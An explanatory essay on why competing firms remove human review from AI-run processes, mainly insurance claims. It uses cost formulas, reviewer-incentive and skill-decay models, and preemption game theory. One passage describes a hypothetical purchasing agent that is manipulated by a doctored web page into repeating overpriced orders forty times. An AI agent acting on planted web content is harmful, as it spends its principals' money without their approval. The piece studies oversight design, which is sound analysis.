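# How competition between firms removes human review from AI-run business processes

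## What human review does in an automated process, and what a race to remove it means

Human review is the step in an automated process where a person examines an AI system's output and can change or stop it before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer reviews a model's recommendation before the bank makes an offer, and a programmer reviews machine-written code before it goes into a product. Review takes time and costs wages, and it catches some mistakes. A firm removes review when it lets outputs take effect without this check, either in every case or in a class of cases, such as insurance claims below a certain amount.

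An insurer that drops human review can pay claims faster and spend less on staff, and its competitors then have to decide whether to follow. A race to remove human review occurs when each firm drops it sooner than it otherwise would because it expects the others to drop it soon. Firms may then remove review while the system still makes errors that a person would have caught. Whether such races happen depends on the market and the law, and some apparent races have simpler causes.

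### One claim, from filing to payment

Since July 2025 the Australian business of the German insurer Allianz has used a system named Project Nemo to handle claims for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imagined customer, Laura in Adelaide, who loses AUD 250 worth of food when a storm cuts her power for 20 hours. She files a claim online, and seven AI programs, which Allianz calls agents, divide the work. A planner starts the process and a cyber agent looks after data security. Other agents confirm that Laura's policy covers spoilage, match the claim to a weather event, look for signs of fraud and work out the payment. An audit agent summarizes this work for a claims handler, who decides whether to pay. The software's part takes less than five minutes.

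Before Nemo, such a claim could take four days or more, because claims teams were busy with the larger losses from the same storm. Allianz now reports that it takes a day, or even hours. The agents finish in minutes, so most of the remaining time must go to waiting for a handler, the handler's decision and the payment. Allianz gives no breakdown, so the handler's check could add anything from a few minutes to most of a day. The delay is probably longest just after a storm, when thousands of people file at once.

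The wage cost is easier to estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Claims Adjusters, Appraisers, Examiners, and Investigators* puts median pay in these US occupations at $37.51 an hour in 2025. Assuming a handler spends five minutes on each summary, the check costs about $3.13 before overheads. For $250 claims, it would pay for itself if it stopped a wrongful full payment more than once in every 80 claims. If the handler spent one minute on each summary, the threshold would be once in every 400 claims.

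That sum counts only overpayments, which the insurer pays for. The American insurer Lemonade, which sells its policies mostly through software, lists overpaid claims among the risks of its AI in its annual report for 2025. When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, it keeps the money and the customer bears the loss. According to Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*, the research group KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in the federal health insurance marketplace in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials patients appealed. These figures don't measure how often AI errs, but they suggest that customers usually won't challenge a wrongful refusal.

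Having a person check each action beforehand can also stop an error from repeating. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that reads a doctored web page and buys from the wrong vendor at 20% above the market price. The agent repeats the mistake forty times before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misreads one page makes one bad order. A person approving each of the agent's orders would have had forty chances to notice the mistake.

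### Checking before, during and after

Nemo's claims handler reviews each action before it is taken. Under monitoring with power to intervene, people watch a running process, often through dashboards or alerts, and can halt it or correct its results, but the system doesn't need their approval before it acts. Under later sampling, staff examine a selection of finished cases to see how well the system is doing. Monitoring and sampling can both be useful, but neither is human review as defined above, because the payment or refusal has already gone out.

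Company language blurs these differences. Allianz applies the phrase "human-in-the-loop" to Nemo, where a person makes the payment decision. In Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the same phrase means that designated people monitor a system and can intervene. Allianz also reports there that it processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025. Staff regularly sample those claims, according to Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*. Because the phrase covers all three arrangements, an outsider learns little from it about whether anyone looks at a claim before Allianz pays it.

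Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, surveys American state and federal bills, which also vary in whether they require human "oversight", "involvement", "review" or "meaningful review". Khan warns that a firm can claim human involvement while its workers merely watch automated decisions, "on" the loop instead of "in" it.

Human review can also exist in name only. The law firm DLA Piper observes that a governance document may place a person in the loop while the actual workflow gives that person little time or information. A lawsuit against the health insurer Cigna alleges an extreme case. According to Insurance Business, the complaint cites news reports that Cigna's PxDx tool denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, with an average review time of about 1.2 seconds. That comes to roughly 100 hours in total. Cigna calls the suit baseless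 and says that PxDx is not AI and applies to a small subset of claims. Nobody can examine a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so a firm that worked at that pace would have removed review in substance, even if a person still signed every file.

The table sorts the common changes by whether they remove review.

| What the firm changes | Does this remove human review? |
|---|---|
| Software drafts decisions that staff used to make unaided, and staff examine every draft | No |
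| Staff examine only the claims that software flags or that exceed a set sum | Yes, for all other claims |
| Software pays approved claims at once, and staff examine proposed refusals | Yes, for approvals |
| Staff stop examining each case and watch a dashboard with a stop button | Yes |
| Staff give up the dashboard and examine a monthly sample | No, because the prior check had already gone, though control loosens further |
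| Staff still sign each case but no longer have time to read it | Yes, in substance |

Examples of firms removing human review for one class of cases are easy to find in insurance. Lemonade reports that it had automated roughly 55% of its claims by the end of 2025, with instant or near-instant processing from start to finish. Its claims bot passes a case to a human expert when it lacks the authority to settle the claim or when it detects a concern. The law can also determine which cases need human review. Many US states now require a clinician to sign off when a health insurer denies care, but insurers can still use AI to flag cases and make recommendations, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*.

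When software selects the cases for human review, the quality of the review depends on how well the software selects them. Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, says that most such systems cannot judge their own limits and so do not reliably pass unusual situations to people. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error-checking in the US food assistance program, comparing staff who check only the cases that AI flags with staff who also carry out ordinary checks on unflagged cases. With weak AI detection, 17 jurisdictions reach the study's target under flag-only checking and 25 under the combined method. Even if the AI catches every error that the simulation treats as detectable, the counts are 21 and 27, because some kinds of error never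 raise a flag. The AI in this simulation looks for errors in benefit cases and does not decide them, so the figures do not apply to insurers, but an insurer's reviewers would also miss mistakes that raise no flag if they saw only flagged cases.

Removing human review is not wrong in itself. EDPS (2026), a checklist from the same European supervisor, recommends oversight in proportion to risk and accepts lighter forms for low-risk uses. Cases like the spoiled refrigerator are a reasonable place to start removing review.

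### Four reasons to drop the check

Human review may no longer be necessary. Suppose claims handlers read 10,000 summaries and change almost none of them. The check then prevents almost no errors for anybody, and dropping it makes sense in any market. In that case, the correction rate should be low before the check is removed, and errors should not rise afterward. But a low correction rate can mislead, because bored or hurried reviewers also change almost nothing. A firm can test for this by adding known errors to the queue. If the handlers catch those and still find few real ones, the system is making few errors.

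Even without competitors, a firm may also drop a check that still catches errors, because wages and delay cost it more than the errors do. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) attributes health insurers' rapid adoption of AI to hopes of streamlining labor-intensive work, reducing errors and freeing reviewers for complex cases. An insurer with no competitors could have the same hopes. If firms remove checks to save money, removal should depend on wages, claim volumes and software prices, and comparable firms should do it at about the same time whether or not they face competition. Errors should also rise somewhat afterwards, whereas they would not if the AI no longer needed the check.

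Sometimes rivals force a firm to remove human review. An insurer may want to keep its claims handlers but start losing customers to a competitor that has dropped its own, cut premiums and begun paying within minutes. A sign of this is that the firm removes review after the rival cuts prices or speeds up service, and only in the product lines or regions where that rival sells. Competition can also encourage firms to keep review. Allianz presents the human decision in Nemo as a commitment to trust, and if customers choose insurers for that reason, removing review would lose business.

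Lastly, a firm may want to be first. It may expect that whoever offers instant payment before the others will win customers who then stay, or will collect claims data that improves its system. It may then preempt its rivals, which means removing the check before any of them does, and earlier than it would if none of them could. A preempting firm will wait if the threat disappears. For example, if it learns that a regulator has barred its rival from automatic payment for two years, it will postpone its own removal, whereas a firm that only wants to save wages will go ahead on the planned date. Losses in the first months after removal are weaker evidence of preemption, since a firm that was too optimistic about its software would suffer them too.

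Only this last reason is strictly preemption, and removing review before rivals do is not enough to show it. If a firm's own costs already favored removing review in March, and it did so then, competition did not affect the timing.

Firms mix these reasons and seldom state them. Any of the four could apply to Lemonade. Its annual report lists intense competition as a threat to profit and advertises claims paid in as little as two seconds. Lemonade's *Shareholder Letter Q4 2025* shows the cost of handling a pet claim falling from $44 in 2021 to $14 in 2025, but a monopolist would have just as much reason to want that saving. The $14 covers all handling, not only human checks. Five minutes of an adjuster's wages would be more than a fifth of it, and a human check's share of the cost grows as the other steps get cheaper.

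### Some economic vocabulary

Market structure means the number and relative size of the firms in a market, how easily new firms can enter, and whether firms compete on price, quantity or quality. A monopoly has one seller, a duopoly has two, and an oligopoly has a few, each large enough that its choices affect the others' profits. In a market of several hundred small firms, one firm's decision to drop review changes little for the others, but in a duopoly it may change a great deal. The leader is the first firm to remove review, and the follower is the second.

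Firms discount future money, which means they count it for less than present money. At a rate of 10% a year, $110 next year is worth $100 today. A firm that keeps review for another year gives up savings now in return for fewer errors, and perhaps a better AI system by the time it removes review. A possible rival gives the firm another reason not to wait.

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each firm, such that no firm could do better by changing only its own choice. In an invented example, two insurers each earn $10 million a year with human review in place. If only one drops review, it earns $12 million and the other earns $6 million. If both drop it, each earns $8 million. Each insurer earns more by dropping review, whatever the other does, so in equilibrium both drop it, and each earns $2 million less than if both had kept it. The example shows only that an equilibrium can be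 bad for the firms whose choices produce it, and it does not involve preemption because it leaves out timing.

An unreviewed error can also cause external harm, which is damage that falls on people other than the firm and that the firm does not pay for. Darapaneni and colleagues define an externality in the usual economic way, as harm to people who are not parties to the arrangement. External harm as defined here also covers harm to a customer like Laura, if the insurer wrongly refuses her claim and she never gets the money back.

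Because of external harm, "too early" has two meanings. A firm may remove review earlier than it would have without rivals, or earlier than is best for everyone, counting firms, customers and bystanders. Removal can be too early in one sense but not the other. A monopolist that ignores external harm may remove review too early for the public even though it has no competitors. A monopolist with captive customers may also keep a slow and nearly useless check for years, and if a rival makes it drop that check sooner, the public benefits.

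This raises the questions of which market structures lead firms to remove human review early, in either sense, and how much liability, insurance, technical standards and laws that require review can change when firms remove it.

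## What review is worth to a firm without rivals

To tell whether rivalry made a firm drop human review early, we need to know when the firm would have dropped it without rivals. That date depends on what reviews and unreviewed errors cost the firm, and both costs change as AI systems improve and as reviewers gain or lose skill.

### The cheapest share of unreviewed cases

Darapaneni and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula. Let *a* be the share of an AI system's actions that take effect without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, meaning the chance of an error times the damage it does. The average cost per action is then

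T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first part is what the firm pays for reviews, and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. The parameter β measures how much errors spread. When β is zero, each unreviewed action does the same harm however many others go unreviewed. When β is positive, each one does more harm as the unreviewed share grows, because one mistake can feed into later actions before anybody notices. For example, the purchasing agent placed forty bad orders after reading one doctored page.

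If errors don't spread, the firm should review everything when h is above c and nothing when h is below it. If they do spread, letting slightly more actions through saves c in review and adds h(1 + 2βa) in harm. Setting the two equal gives the cheapest unreviewed share:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

When h is at least c, this is zero or less, and the firm should review everything. When h is c/(1 + 2β) or lower, it is one or more, and the firm should review nothing. Darapaneni and colleagues overlook this second limit and conclude that full autonomy doesn't pay when errors spread. But at β = 1.5, the value in their own examples, it pays once the harm per action falls to a quarter of the cost of a review.

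Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle $250 claims. The figures here are invented but close to those for Allianz's spoiled-food claims. A review costs $3.00. The AI wrongly pays one claim in 250 in full, so h is $1.00, and β is 1.5. The insurer minimizes its costs by leaving two-thirds of claims unreviewed, which costs an average of $2.33 per claim, compared with $3.00 if it reviewed every claim and $2.50 if it reviewed none.

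By the same figures, the insurer should start to remove review when the AI's error rate falls below 1.2%, or one claim in 83, and drop the last checks when it reaches 0.3%, or one in 333. If the error rate halves every year, removal takes two years. A rival that pushed the insurer to drop all review at 0.6% would bring full removal forward by one year.

Real firms can't yet draw up such a timetable with any confidence. Darapaneni and colleagues say nobody has estimated the harm per unreviewed action or the spread of errors in a working system. The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the cheapest share of actions to leave unreviewed in the example rises from 67% to 83%, because each $3.00 spent on review prevents less harm.

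### When the firm pays for only part of the harm

A firm that minimizes its own costs counts only the harm it pays for. Suppose the insurer's AI also refuses some valid claims, and customers who never appeal lose, on average, another $1.40 per unreviewed claim. The total harm per unreviewed claim is then $2.40, but the insurer pays only $1.00 of it. The table gives average costs per claim, assuming both kinds of error spread at the same rate.

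| Share of claims unreviewed | Cost of reviews | Errors the insurer pays for | Insurer's total | Total with customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $0.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 8% | $2.75 | $0.09 | $2.84 | $2.98 |
| 67% | $1.00 | $1.33 | $2.33 | $4.20 |
| All | $0.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $6.00 |

The insurer still prefers to leave two-thirds of claims unreviewed. Counting everyone's losses, the best share to leave unreviewed is about 8%, and the insurer's choice costs $1.22 more per claim. Competition plays no part in this result. The insurer would choose 8% if it had to compensate customers for the $1.40, so its choice depends heavily on how much of the harm liability law makes it pay for.

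### Paying people to look for rare errors

The analysis so far assumes that the cost of a review stays fixed as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that it rises. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they call this the human-AI contracting paradox, in which a firm must pay people more to stay alert for the AI's errors as those errors become rarer.

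Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the employer can see whether the final answer is right but not how hard the reviewer works, and can't pay less than zero. The AI errs with probability *p*. When *p* is small, a reviewer who makes no effort and submits the AI's answer is almost always right. Extra effort changes the answer only in the rare cases where the AI was wrong, so a bonus for right answers mostly pays the reviewer for the AI's work.

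In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer who puts in effort *e*, between 0 and 1, catches that share of the AI's errors and would need e²/2 dollars to make up for the effort. Catching half the errors therefore takes 12.5 cents' worth of effort. To get the reviewer to do that, the employer must offer a bonus of 0.5/p dollars for every right answer, where p is the AI's error rate. The bonus is $5 when the AI errs in 10% of cases, $50 at 1% and $500 at 0.1%. For the insurer with $250 claims, catching half the errors at a 1% error rate saves only $1.25 per claim, so no sensible insurer would offer the $50 bonus.

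More elaborate bonus schemes may do better. Yin and colleagues show that the pay needed under any scheme based only on accuracy still grows without limit as errors become rarer, but the minimum they prove for these schemes grows much more slowly than the minimum for a simple bonus. If reviewers care only about expected pay, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the minimum by ten for a simple bonus and by 1.5 for accuracy-based schemes in general.

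Their remedy is to plant errors. In a small share of cases, the employer already knows the right answer and makes the AI give a wrong one. It pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. With errors planted in 5% of cases and a $10 bonus, the reviewer in the example again catches half of all errors. The bonuses now average 25 cents per case, however good the AI is. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, and the employer has to make sure no planted error reaches a customer.

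Yin and colleagues had data labeling in mind, where firms often pay by measured accuracy. Claims handlers on a salary can still be promoted or dismissed, and their effort isn't wholly hidden, because managers can see how long a file stays open. The paradox should matter most where a review leaves little trace, such as a click on an approval button. Wharton warns that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails. Instead of paying more, it says, a firm may delay better AI, choose less reliable AI that keeps people engaged, or rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures. The last option removes review, and a firm that doesn't plant errors will reach it sooner than the timetable above implies.

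### When automation gets cheaper faster than checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies a similar comparison to the whole economy. It orders tasks by difficulty and gives each a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify the result equals the verifier's wage, times the delay before an error is apparent, divided by the verifier's experience. A firm automates a task when that costs less than human labor, and verifies the result when that costs less than a budget reflecting what safety is worth to the firm.

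The two tests sort tasks into four groups. Catalini and colleagues worry most about the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which they call the "runaway risk zone". More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, until AI can do them all at a profit. But it doesn't shorten the delay or add to human experience, so the zone grows.

Experience may even shrink. In the model, people gain it by doing the work or practicing in simulations, and lose a fixed fraction each year. If AI does half of the hands-on work and no practice replaces it, experience can eventually fall by half, which doubles the cost of each check. A firm that would pay up to $5.00 for a check then drops one whose cost has risen from $3.00 to $6.00. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop", because junior staff used to learn from the routine work that AI now does.

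In this model, it is rational for a firm to use AI without verifying its output, because the firm gets all of the savings and pays for only part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues often write of competitive pressure, but the firm would have this incentive without it. Rivals can also weaken checks by free-riding, without any race to remove them. Each firm's work on verification produces tools and knowledge that other firms can use, so each leaves some of that work to the others.

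The model's "verification" is broader than human review. It includes finding out afterward whether a result was good, so the length of the delay matters. A lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was sound, and somebody has to be accountable for it in the meantime. A claims handler can check a spoiled-food claim against the weather record in minutes. The model implies that firms should keep checking tasks that are as easy to verify as the food claim. Insurers have nevertheless fully automated many small, simple claims, probably because checking a $250 claim prevents little loss and so gets a tiny budget. The simplest form of the model doesn't account for this, because it gives every task the same budget.

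The prediction of a widening gap also depends on verification remaining slow and human, which is already untrue in some fields. A compiler reports certain programming mistakes within milliseconds, and proof-checking software can test every step of a formal proof. Catalini and colleagues accept that such tasks are easy to verify. They also consider using AI to check other AI, at a cost that falls with computing power, as the cost of automation does, but they object that the checker may share blind spots with the system it checks.

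How much this matters depends on how much the errors overlap. Suppose an AI system gets 100 cases wrong and an AI checker misses 10 of them. A second checker that also misses one error in ten, independently of the first, would leave about one error. If it misses the same cases as the first, all 10 remain. Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for shared errors but don't measure it. An insurer could measure it by giving its checkers claims with known mistakes.

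If the checking software is good and independent of the system it checks, the gap need not widen. Firms would still remove human review, often rightly, because the software would do the checking. But if the software makes the same mistakes as the first system, a firm may see few reported errors and drop human review, the only check that would have caught those mistakes.

### Partial automation as a lasting outcome

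*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a study of computer vision, gives a reason for people to stay involved even in the long run. Each further gain in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm may stop at a system that does most of a task and leave the rest to people. Li and colleagues estimated these costs for 420 tasks, such as inspecting luggage, in 263 occupations, using training experiments, wage data and a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts.

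When each firm has to develop its own system, firms can profitably automate tasks, or parts of tasks, that account for 10.8% of the wages that computer vision could replace. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation 2.4. For the other 89.2%, the fixed cost of development exceeds the savings.

The result reverses if a single system serves everyone in the economy who does the same task. Full automation then becomes the cheapest choice for 95.8% of those wages, and nearly all of the rest is partly automated. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit and still describe partial automation as often the rational long-run outcome, but their numbers support that only where firms can't share development costs. Many firms now buy AI as a service, which moves them toward sharing those costs. An insurer that needs a system trained on its own policies and claims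 can share less of the cost.

Partial automation also differs from human review. In the study, people do the part of the task that the AI doesn't do, and they don't necessarily check the AI's part. The model requires a fixed accuracy for each task and assigns no cost to the remaining errors, so it can't show what checking for them would be worth.

### Whether a firm can bring review back

Technically, restoring review can be as simple as changing a setting so that claims wait for approval again. The firm also needs people who can approve them. If it has dismissed its handlers, it must hire and train new ones, and if it has moved them to other work, they may be out of practice. Customers used to payment in seconds may also object to waiting.

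In models of preemption races, moving first is valuable because the move is hard to reverse, so a rival has to treat it as permanent. If an insurer could restore review overnight at no cost, removing it would not commit the insurer to operating without it. Removing review is probably easy to undo in the first weeks and gets harder as staff leave and skills fade.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model the loss of skill. A firm's AI outperforms its workers when it functions but sometimes fails, and a worker then has to do the job alone. The firm decides how much of the work to route through the worker. Workers lose skill when they leave tasks to a functioning AI, and they gain it by staying involved and by practicing when the AI fails. To keep skill constant, the share of work that passes through the worker must be

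γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the probability that the AI fails, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of their illustrations, 0.5 and 0.3, the worker must take part in 57% of the work when the AI fails 45% of the time. If it fails 5% of the time, the share is 92%. Better AI gives the worker fewer failures to learn from, so it takes more involvement to keep the same skill.

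The firm has the opposite incentive. As failures become rarer it has less use for a fallback, and Singh and colleagues show that a single firm then involves the worker less, or at most as much as before. Competition for staff can change this, because some workers who can move to another employer will prefer jobs that build their skills, and a firm may keep them involved to attract them. In other cases mobility makes the firm invest less in training, because workers take their skills with them when they leave.

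Failures in this model are visible, like a system outage, and a worker steps in when one happens, but human review exists mainly to catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. The model also assumes that involving the worker lowers output whenever the AI is functioning, which isn't true of a reviewer who corrects mistakes. Its account of how skill fades still applies to human review.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) applies the same formula to particular occupations. It estimates that radiologists would need to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from AI to preserve their unaided skill. That figure assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper also considers the case where actively checking a correct output teaches something, which can make the required share much lower. In the example with a 5% failure rate, the share drops from 92% to 53% if checking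 a correct output teaches half as much as finding an error. The share still rises as AI improves, unless checking a correct output teaches just as much as diagnosing a failure.

So it matters whether reviewing AI output keeps people skilled. At Google, AI wrote about three-quarters of new code in 2026 and engineers approved it, according to Singh and colleagues. If approving code keeps them skilled, those engineers can go on catching mistakes for years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that it usually doesn't, because "oversight degrades the overseer": people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop reading them closely, lose track of what the system is doing and get less practice at the work itself. If developers then train the system on those careless approvals, its mistakes may become harder to correct.

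This position paper draws together research on aviation, medicine, coding and other fields, but it doesn't measure how fast reviewers' skills decline. Singh and colleagues do cite a study that suggests such a decline. After experienced doctors began to use AI routinely in colonoscopies, their detection rate for precancerous growths when working without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. These doctors had worked alongside the AI, so keeping a person involved was not enough to preserve the skill.

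If Mitchell and colleagues are right, review loses some of its value before a firm removes it. A firm may keep review for years while it becomes less useful, then correctly find that it catches little, and drop it. Bringing back the same procedure wouldn't restore the protection it once gave. To keep review useful, Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue, and making them stop and think at important points. All of these make review more expensive, which gives a firm more reason to remove it.

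There may be a cheaper way to keep the removal of review reversible. When the insurer's error rate reaches 0.3%, dropping all review becomes the cheapest policy, but keeping 10% of claims under review would cost only about one cent more per claim, or roughly $1,100 a year on 100,000 claims. That would keep a few people in practice, who could train others if review had to return. They would need to work through enough of their claims unaided to keep their skills. The extra cost would rise as the AI improved, reaching nearly $11,000 a year at an error rate of 0.2%.

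### When removal is efficient

Removing review from a class of cases is efficient when the reviews cost more than the harm they prevent, counting everyone's losses. In the formula, the full harm replaces the firm's own share. A firm should also count the likely cost of bringing review back. If it has a one-in-five chance of needing a review team again, and rebuilding the team would cost $400,000, removal has to save at least $80,000 to be worthwhile.

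Firms can often do better than having people review the same share of all kinds of cases. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people. Their participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, so reviewing those cases would have achieved less. Showing people the AI's prediction in the uncertain cases added almost no further benefit.

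For an insurer, this supports paying clear claims at once and having handlers review doubtful ones, provided that the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The insurer can test that by having handlers check a random sample of the decisions the AI was confident about, including refusals.

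## Two rivals and the race to be first

A firm without rivals can keep human review until removing it is profitable, but a firm that waits while it has a rival may lose customers if the rival removes review first. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the early 1980s, mostly for machinery that lowers production costs. They ask when a firm should adopt a technology whose price falls every year if the firm's profit also depends on when its competitor adopts it. This section treats removing human review as adopting such a technology.

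### Two firms with fixed dates

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) sets out the basic problem with two identical firms that learn of a cost-cutting innovation. A firm that adopts early earns more in the meantime, partly at its rival's expense, while a firm that waits pays less for the innovation. Each firm chooses its adoption date at the start and keeps to it whatever the other does, which economists call precommitment.

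The example here uses two invented insurers that settle claims with AI. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Firms that have removed review | Yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 each |
| One | 18 for the leader, 7 for the follower |
| Both | 11 each |

These profits meet the conditions that *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) gives for Reinganum's model. A firm earns the most when only it has removed review and the least when only its rival has, and each firm earns slightly more when both have removed review than when neither has. The first firm to remove review must also gain more from doing so than the second. Here the first gains 8 a year and the second gains 4.

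Part of each firm's gain comes out of its rival's profit, an effect called business stealing. When the leader removes review, the follower loses 3 a year. When the follower removes it too, the leader loses 7, which is more than the follower gains.

Removing review in year *t* costs 100e^(−0.2t), which is 100 today and halves about every three and a half years. *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology* (Hendricks, 1992) uses the same kind of cost curve. The discount rate is 10%.

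A firm that waits gives up the extra profit from removal but saves in two ways. The cost falls at a rate of 20% a year, and the firm keeps its money for longer, which is worth another 10%. Waiting therefore saves 30% of the current cost per year, or 30e^(−0.2t), and the firm should remove review when this saving has fallen to the size of the extra profit:

Leader: 8 = 30e^(−0.2t), so t = 5 ln(30/8) = 6.6

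Follower: 4 = 30e^(−0.2t), so t = 5 ln(30/4) = 10.1

The leader pays 26.7 to remove review in year 6.6, and the follower pays 13.3 in year 10.1. Counting all future profits and costs at their present value, the leader is worth 102.0 and the follower 94.2. Each would be worth 100 if neither ever removed review. Since the firms are identical, either could be the leader.

The two identical firms in the example choose dates three and a half years apart. Reinganum's *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (1981) attributes this kind of gap purely to strategic behavior. Milliou and Petrakis's *Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition* (2009), following an earlier paper by Quirmbach, instead attributes it to the falling cost and the smaller gain from adopting second. The example supports the second explanation. If the only firm to remove review earned 14 instead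 of 18, the first and second removals would each add 4 a year, and both firms would choose year 10.1. So insurers dropping review one after another is not by itself evidence of a race.

### Firms that can react

With fixed dates, the follower has no reason to remove review before the leader. If it did so in year 6.5, the leader would still remove review in year 6.6, and the follower would have paid a high price for a few weeks of extra profit. The follower would be worth 91.4, less than the 94.2 it gets by waiting until year 10.1.

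Suppose a leader plans to move in year 6.6, but its rival moves in year 6.5. If the leader can change its plans, it will wait until year 10.1, the best date for a follower. The rival would then have the market advantage for three and a half years and be worth 102.0. Each firm therefore has a strong reason to move just before the other.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out the outcome of this kind of race. Their firms see each other's moves and can respond immediately. Once one firm has removed review, the follower no longer has to anticipate its rival's move, so it picks the date that is best for itself, year 10.1 in the example. Both firms can foresee this, so the value of leading and the value of following depend only on when the first removal happens.

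Let *x* = e^(−0.1t) be the present value of a dollar received in year *t*, the year of the first removal, and let *z* = 0.365 be the present value of a dollar received in year 10.1. A profit of 10 a year forever is worth 100, and the discounted cost of removal is 100x³. For any first removal up to year 10.1, the two values are

Leader: L = 100(1 − x) + 180(x − z) + 110z − 100x³

Follower: F = 100(1 − x) + 70(x − z) + 110z − 100z³

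In each line, the first three terms are the profits before either firm removes review, while only one has, and after both have. The last term is the firm's own cost. The table gives these values for several dates, along with the value to each firm if both remove review on the same day.

| Year of first removal | Leader | Follower | Each firm, if both remove together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4 | 79.7 | 10.0 |
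| 2.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 53.6 |
| 4.0 | 97.9 | 89.6 | 76.6 |
| 6.6 | 102.0 | 94.2 | 91.4 |
| 10.1 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

Both firms would like to lead, by removing human review first, in year 6.6. If one plans to, the other does better by going slightly earlier, and then the first does better by going earlier still. At year 4.0 leading is still worth 8.3 more than following, so the firms keep moving their dates earlier until year 2.0, when leading and following are worth the same. Before then, removal costs so much that each firm would prefer the other to lead.

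This result is rent equalization: the race to be first continues until leading pays no more than following. Setting L equal to F gives

110(x − z) = 100(x³ − z³)

The left side is how much more profit the leader makes than the follower, which is 11 a year from the first removal to the second. The right side is the extra amount the leader pays for going early. In year 2.0 both sides equal 49.8, so the cost of going early cancels out the leader's extra profit.

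The leader pays 66.8 to remove review in year 2.0, when waiting until year 6.6 would have cut the cost to 26.7. In year 2.0, waiting would save it 20 a year in removal costs and lose it 8 a year in profit, if it could be sure that its rival would wait too. The follower is also worse off, because it spends eight years at a disadvantage instead of the three and a half it would face if the leader waited until year 6.6. Each firm ends up worth 85.2, compared with 100 if neither ever removes review.

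In this example, the race to be first brings the first removal of human review forward by 4.6 years. An insurer whose rival could never remove review would still remove its own, in year 6.6, because the gain of 8 and the falling cost would be the same. If a regulator banned the rival from removing review only until year 5, the insurer would remove its own just before the ban ended and would be worth 100.6.

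The calculation assumes that firms can respond almost instantly. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) shows that when two firms can act only on set dates and behave alike, the outcome approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's as the dates get closer together. With one decision date a year, Steg's formulas give a much milder race in the example. From year 3, each insurer removes review with some probability at each date. The first removal comes in year 4.6 on average, and each firm is worth 91.9. The chance that both remove review on the same date is about one in four, and each is then worse off than if it had let the other lead. Insurers that set their claims rules once a year should therefore race less than insurers that can change them overnight.

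Rent equalization holds for two firms, but Fudenberg and Tirole found that it does not hold in general with more than two. Hendricks shows that even small doubts about whether a rival would ever go first can slow the race.

### When both firms wait

If the sole remover's profit is 16 instead of 18 and nothing else changes, the best date to lead is year 8.0, when waiting saves 6 a year. The follower still catches up in year 10.1, so the lead lasts about two years and the leader is worth 99.6.

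The firms can do better by waiting together. If both remove review on the same day, each gains only 1 a year, from 10 to 11, so the best joint date is when waiting saves just 1:

1 = 30e^(−0.2t), so t = 5 ln(30) = 17.0

By then removal costs only 3.3, and each firm is worth 101.2. Neither firm gains by removing review earlier. A firm that did so before year 10.1 would be worth at most 99.6. If it did so between years 10.1 and 17.0, its rival would follow at once, so it would get no lead and would pay more for removal than if it had waited. Late removal is therefore an equilibrium, and the firms can reach it without an agreement.

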